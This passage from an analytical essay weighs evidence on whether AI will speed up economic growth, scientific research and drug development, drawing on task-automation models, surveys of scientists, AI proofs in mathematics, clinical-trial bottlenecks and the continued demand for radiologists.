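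Their historical estimates support Clancy. They estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while growth stayed steady. However, they got these figures by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". They also estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if ChatGPT's answers put the pace of automation at twice its true rate.

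In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that research in the model improves machines equally at all tasks, whereas companies would direct it at the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Besiroglu made the point about bottlenecks in 2023, and Clancy replied that the incentive to automate expensive work has existed for a century, during which research spending rose but growth did not. Clancy's reply is good if AI automates one task at a time, as earlier machines did, but weaker if one system can learn thousands of jobs.

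Epoch's own model gives much higher growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth could pass 20 percent a year once AI can do just 30 percent of tasks. The model assumes an elasticity of about 0.6 and lets investors spend heavily on chips, so the digital workforce grows very fast. With several added obstacles, such as workers who can't change jobs, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. But the model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion in commitments that Potlogea and Ho cite. By default, it forecasts 23 percent growth for 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They take the model as a reason for moderate confidence in explosive growth, which is roughly what Besiroglu concluded.

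### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, offers some direct evidence about bottlenecks in research. It asked 637 researchers in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. On average they said that it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, as Clancy's model predicts when AI speeds up having ideas more than testing them, though about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The time savings are also small compared with the forecasts, since someone who does 45 hours of work in 38 is only about 18 percent faster.

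Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates that if scientists made full use of today's AI, it could take over 27 to 52 percent of their hours, depending on the field, and output would roughly double in statistics and computer science. The task model gives nearly the same answer, since handing over 52 percent of the hours makes research 1/0.48, or about 2.1, times as fast. Output would rise about 16-fold only if AI did every step. So most of the speedup the company's leader has promised depends on the steps AI can't yet do.

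AI companies accept that testing is the slow part of science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck. OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji found in *Science at the Frontier* (2026) that scientists mostly use ChatGPT away from the bench, with reading and writing making up over half of the average scientist's use. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but the sample came from people enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

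### Mathematics, where nobody waits for an experiment

Pure mathematics needs no cells, rockets or patients, and a computer can check many proofs. If physical experiments and slow verification are what hold AI back in other fields, mathematics should advance much faster, as it did in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that mathematicians could verify the counterexample extremely quickly.

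These results count against the idea that raw intelligence was never scarce. Very able people had failed to solve the Erdős problem for 80 years, even though it required no equipment or permits. The results don't refute Clancy, who expected explosive progress in fields with few bottlenecks. But they make it harder to argue that AI's own abilities will hold science back, so the case for bottlenecks now rests more on experiments, data and institutions.

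### Whether AI has to learn on the job

Asterisk returned to the subject in April 2025 with *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at Open Philanthropy who studies how to prepare for advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. They discussed whether the outside world slows down the development of AI as well as its use. Narayanan thinks it does. An agent that books travel, for example, has to fail at odd cases before it can handle them. Much of that learning has to happen in real organisations, where mistakes are expensive and customers don't want to be experimented on. He therefore expects AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades.

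Cotra answered that AI might learn most of what it needs from other tasks. She suggested that training on ten million rounds of various video games might cut the number of real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. She worried that companies would use their systems mainly to improve AI and put little effort into products. The public would then see modest effects for a while, followed by very large ones within a few years. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she said there was a pretty good chance of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050.

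Unlike Clancy and Besiroglu, they named evidence that could arrive soon. Narayanan said he would change his mind substantially if AI companies began letting their own systems make broad decisions, or if by 2026 a general assistant could book flights and send emails reliably enough for people to want it. He also wanted to see a lab teach an AI some real-world skill, such as planning a wedding, with little or no real-world practice. METR's rising time horizons don't show whether labs can do this, because software tasks are easy to practice and a computer can often check the answers.

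Cotra also pointed out that although cautious professions and regulators delay when AI takes over the last job, they would not delay its first harmful use. Jones agrees that weak links can make AI more dangerous even while they hold back its benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he explains that an attacker has to break only one link, for example by hacking a virology lab.

### More papers and less understanding

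Three months later, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* that AI may make the bottleneck worse. The number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by the measures they cite, progress stayed constant or slowed. Their evidence includes Collison and Nielsen's survey and Clancy's calculation that the share of Nobel-winning discoveries published in the previous 20 years fell from 90 percent in 1970 to 50 percent by 2015. Each measure has faults, and on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they describe one of the best known, a decline in "disruptive" papers, as preliminary.

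Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the growing number of papers is part of the problem. Scientists can read only so much, so they fall back on work that everyone already cites and overlook strange new ideas. Speeding up the writing of papers is then like adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth causes the jam. AI also adds errors. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning, made before chatbots were common, had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields.

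Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI may give scientists answers without understanding. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well by adding ever more small circles to the orbits, and better predictions would not have shown them that the theory was wrong. A run of AI proofs could also put students off an area of mathematics, even if the proofs were correct. Students stopped entering the theory of foliations after the mathematician William Thurston proved so many of its main theorems, although plenty of interesting questions remained. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that mathematics is an extreme case, since understanding is its whole purpose, while a better weather forecast is useful even if nobody can explain it.

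Some later evidence supports them. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes research finding that scientists who use AI publish more papers, receive more citations and get promoted sooner, but that their work covers a narrower set of questions. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists working on fashionable topics may adopt AI sooner.

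A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the essay describes systems like the language models of July 2025, while the leaders of AI companies are talking about very different future systems. Narayanan and Kapoor do mostly describe present tools, and an AI that could find errors and propose better theories would resolve several of their complaints. But it would not give scientists more time to read. If people still had to decide which results to trust and build on, better AI would produce more papers worth reading than they could get through, and they could keep up only by leaving some of that judgment to the AI.

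## Works in Progress writers on medicine

Nobody knows whether a drug works until people have taken it, yet the lab optimists make their largest promises about medicine. In 2025 Demis Hassabis said that AI might help cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". Dattani and Jacob Trefethen, who funds medical research at Open Philanthropy, discussed his claim that year in "Will AI solve medicine?", an episode of Hard Drugs, a podcast from Works in Progress and Open Philanthropy. They followed a drug from the first idea to the patient and asked what AI could speed up at each stage. Both ended up disagreeing with Hassabis, though Trefethen considers himself more optimistic than the average scientist.

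### Finding a drug

Researchers have often found drugs without understanding the disease. In the 1990s, researchers tested the drug xanomeline on Alzheimer's patients and found that it reduced hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so they shelved it. Others later worked out that it acts on similar receptors in the brain and the gut, and paired it with a second drug that blocks its effect outside the brain. Regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. Trefethen hopes AI will spot such second uses much sooner. These uses are especially valuable because manufacturers already know how to make many of the drugs cheaply.

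But an AI reading the medical literature can only find clues that somebody has recorded. Dattani describes a cluster of motor neurone disease in a small Alpine town. Researchers interviewed the patients and their families about their work, habits and food, and found that all 13 patients had eaten false morels, a poisonous wild mushroom, while nobody in the comparison group had. Nobody had written down what the patients ate before these interviews, so an AI could not have made the connection.

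AI has done best where good data already existed. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that AlphaFold had a huge archive of clean protein structures to learn from and a clearly defined answer to produce. Dattani also relays the biologist Claus Wilke's warning that papers between 2003 and 2009 made it seem that one problem in protein design after another had been solved, when researchers are still working on all of them.

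Before testing a drug on people, researchers try it on cells and usually on two animal species. Many drugs that work in mice fail in humans, and Trefethen doubts that researchers can learn much about Alzheimer's from mice. He hopes that in a few decades medicine will rely on mice far less. One possible replacement is a virtual cell, a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a change in its genes. In 2012 a Stanford team simulated an entire bacterium with about 600 genes in steps of one second, though an enzyme in a real cell may collide with other molecules tens of thousands of times in a second. Newer models use much more data, but researchers still need more experiments to check their predictions. Dattani compares the models to weather forecasts, which improve only when forecasters check them against the weather.

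### Testing it in people

In phase one trials, researchers usually give a drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to see whether it is safe. They then test it on perhaps hundreds of patients in phase two and often thousands in phase three. The FDA then takes 6 to 10 months to review the results. Dattani and Trefethen think AI could match patients to trials and find biomarkers, which are early signs in the blood or tissue that a treatment is working. Researchers would still have to show that changing the biomarker changes the disease.

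Trials are often slow because researchers have to wait for enough cases to tell whether a vaccine works. Researchers testing a vaccine against hepatitis C had to recruit people who inject drugs, keep in touch with them and wait until enough of them caught the virus. After six years they concluded that the vaccine probably didn't work. Researchers can sometimes shorten or avoid the wait without AI by designing the trial differently. Dattani estimates that an ordinary trial of whether a Zika vaccine prevents birth defects would need hundreds of thousands of participants. A challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers who aren't pregnant, could test protection against infection with a few hundred. In Britain, the RECOVERY trial saved time during the pandemic by comparing a dozen COVID treatments with a single control group.

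Trefethen expects AI to help least with safety. About 1 in 100,000 people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after an mRNA COVID vaccine. A trial that gave the vaccine to 15,000 people would most likely include no cases. Other harms take years to appear. Trefethen thinks very sick patients may accept a drug with less safety data, but he would hesitate to recommend a daily pill to prevent Alzheimer's before anyone had taken it for five years. He admits that someone he respects considers him far too cautious.

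### Making it and getting it to patients

Factories can make the active ingredient of many ordinary pills for pennies, but antibodies are much harder to make. After 50 years of improvements, Trefethen says, manufacturers still can't get the price below $10 a gram, which is too expensive for protecting West African children from malaria each rainy season. He expects investment and years of adjustments in factories to lower the price, with AI helping a little. Treatments made from a patient's own cells are even harder to make, and they need trained staff to give them.

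Amodei is more hopeful about this stage. He writes that medicine has an unusually strong record of putting its inventions to use, and that drugs generally reach patients once companies have developed them. But malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, half a century after the discovery of artemisinin, a cheap and effective cure. Some patients live too far from a clinic, and others get fake or substandard pills. The United States spends about $12,000 a person on health each year and Nigeria about $90, so Amodei's description fits rich countries much better than poor ones. Trefethen notes that even in the United States, many prisoners with hepatitis C go without the cure because prisons haven't budgeted for it.

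Money also determines which drugs companies test. No company has much reason to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars finding out whether lithium orotate, a cheap supplement, prevents Alzheimer's, because any rival could then sell it. Trefethen suspects that very capable AIs would often recommend reforms that people already know about, such as paying for new antibiotics by annual subscription. Governments could start on these reforms now. Egypt cut hepatitis C from probably more than 10 percent of its population to near zero in a few years by screening and treating people.

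### Whether better drugs make trials faster

Trefethen's main hope for trials is that AI will supply better drugs, because researchers need fewer patients to prove a large effect. In a simple comparison of averages, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. The cancer drug Gleevec did so well in phase two that the FDA approved it before the phase three results came in. Researchers stopped an early trial of the HIV drug AZT after 19 patients on the placebo and only one on the drug had died.

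Amodei makes the same argument in his essay. He writes that a lot of the slowness of trials, "though by no means all", comes from testing drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so only a huge study can show whether it is worth taking. He contrasts this with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which won approval in nine months. He thinks about a year per drug, from start to finish, would be fast enough for his compressed century.

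The vaccines worked very well, but Dattani gives other reasons they were developed so quickly. Volunteers were easy to find, infections were common, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. Government money also let companies run several phases at once instead of waiting for each to succeed. An effective drug for a rare or slow-progressing disease would have few of these advantages.

Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher and a fellow of the Roots of Progress Institute, gives the most detailed reply to Amodei. She co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for faster and cheaper trials, and discussed its ideas with Dattani in *How to speed up clinical trials* (2026), an episode of the Works in Progress podcast. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop* she describes Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market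 has doubled roughly every nine years since the 1950s. The cost rose about a hundredfold in 60 years, while the tools for discovering drugs improved enormously.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo criticises Amodei for predicting that trials will take one year. In Patel's transcript of the interview she quotes, Amodei says trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast", and it is Patel who then supposes that they take a year. But the figure is close to the one in Amodei's own essay, so her criticism still applies.

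Teslo mainly argues that raising a trial's chance of success does not necessarily make it faster. Only about 10 percent of the drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that figure. But recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes time however good the drug is. Teslo also doubts that AI will soon predict success with near certainty, because most models are trained on data from animals and from cells in dishes. The missing human data would have to come from small early trials, so researchers need to run many more of them before AI can predict the results of later trials that reliably.

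For many chronic diseases, a trial's endpoint, the outcome used to judge the drug, takes years to observe. Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which has an unusually reliable animal test. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and 84 percent of phase three osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent across all diseases. This is roughly what the lab optimists hope AI will do for other diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. The endpoint is fractures, which are infrequent, so companies must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Raising the success rate from 58 to 84 percent cuts the phase three cost of each successful drug by less than a third. The cheap osteoporosis drugs already on the market probably deter investors too.

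Teslo gives too little weight to the size of a drug's effect. She mentions in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug works overwhelmingly well, but doesn't consider this a general solution. Gleevec and AZT suggest Amodei is right about powerful drugs for people already very ill. Teslo has the better argument on prevention and slow diseases, because even with a perfect drug, researchers would have to wait until enough people in the control group fell ill.

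Teslo proposes two main reforms. One is to use more surrogate endpoints, early measurements that reliably predict the outcome patients care about. Bone density could stand in for fractures, for example, but the effort to get it accepted took 12 years. Rival companies held the data separately, and none had much reason to pay for a measure that all of them could use. The other reform is to copy Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator, which can still halt them. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports her project, also proposes easier challenge trials, fair pay for volunteers and AI tools for regulators.

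Amodei also wants reform. He told Patel that he expects AI to discover drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up". Cowen has much the same worry about the FDA.

### What faster discovery does to the timeline

Suppose that discovering a drug takes five years and testing it takes seven. These round numbers are only for illustration, since both vary enormously between diseases. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5, so the drug arrives only 1.6 times as fast. The table adds the 10 percent success rate that Teslo gives and shows what would happen if AI tripled it.

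| What changes | Years to develop one drug | Successes per 100 drugs entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 10 |
| Discovery is ten times faster | 7.5 | 10 |
| Three times as many drugs succeed | 12 | 30 |
| Both | 7.5 | 30 |
| Both, and trials take one year | 1.5 | 30 |

The third row shows the optimists' stronger reply to Teslo. No trial gets shorter, but patients get three times as many new drugs from the same number of trials. If every drug succeeded, they would get ten times as many. Faster discovery could add to this by sending more drugs into trials, if companies could find the money and volunteers. Trefethen says only about 5 percent of Americans have ever taken part in a trial.

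If trials take seven years, the first of the better drugs would still reach patients seven years after entering trials, when most of Amodei's 5 to 10 years have passed. Only the last row, an eightfold speedup that depends on one-year trials, comes close to his tenfold figure for a single drug. For osteoporosis, three to five years of follow-up plus the FDA's review would take between three and a half and almost six years, even if AI did everything before phase three instantly.

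### Why hospitals still want radiologists

Deena Mousa, who also works at Open Philanthropy, wrote about what happens once an AI tool exists. Works in Progress published her essay "The algorithm will see you now" in September 2025, and it also appeared as *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Radiology seems ideal for AI because the images are digital and accuracy is easy to test. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now." The next year, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Later models beat radiologists on benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases.

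American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists was still growing in 2026, even though about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices the FDA had cleared were for radiology.

One reason is that the models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained elsewhere, and one radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Doctors also behave differently when they have software. In a 2004 trial, specialists reading mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without prompts found 68 percent. Many of the specialists with prompts seem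 to have assumed that a scan was clear if the software didn't mark anything.

Rules and insurance also keep a doctor involved. The FDA demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and a company that retrains its model needs new approval. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, because they fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

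Finally, reading scans is only part of the job. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it and the rest supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors and patients. On the task model from the Asterisk debate, a radiologist who could read scans instantly could handle about 1.6 times as many cases. But people may order more scans when scanning gets faster. American use of medical imaging rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital systems. A similar rise would use up the whole gain, and no radiologist would lose their job. The 36 percent figure may be out of date, however. One reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides read scans.

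Mousa's essay is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results in practice. It doesn't show that AI adds little, because radiologists can be in demand even while each gets more done. Most of the tools she describes also look for a single problem in one type of scan, and she accepts that sharp improvements in AI could change the situation.

The case is weaker evidence about discovery, because a hospital needs a model that is right about almost every patient, whereas a researcher looking for a drug can throw away most of an AI's suggestions if a few are good. For example, if an AI designs new proteins as possible drugs and only 10 percent of them bind to their targets in the body, the researcher can discard the rest.

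A 10 percent success rate would be a good start for discovery, though it would make a diagnostic tool useless. If each protein design independently has a 10 percent chance of binding to its target, a lab that tests 20 of them has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. Researchers still have to find out whether that protein reaches the right tissue, is safe and helps patients. If it passes those tests, somebody has to manufacture it, and proteins usually cost far more to make than ordinary pills.
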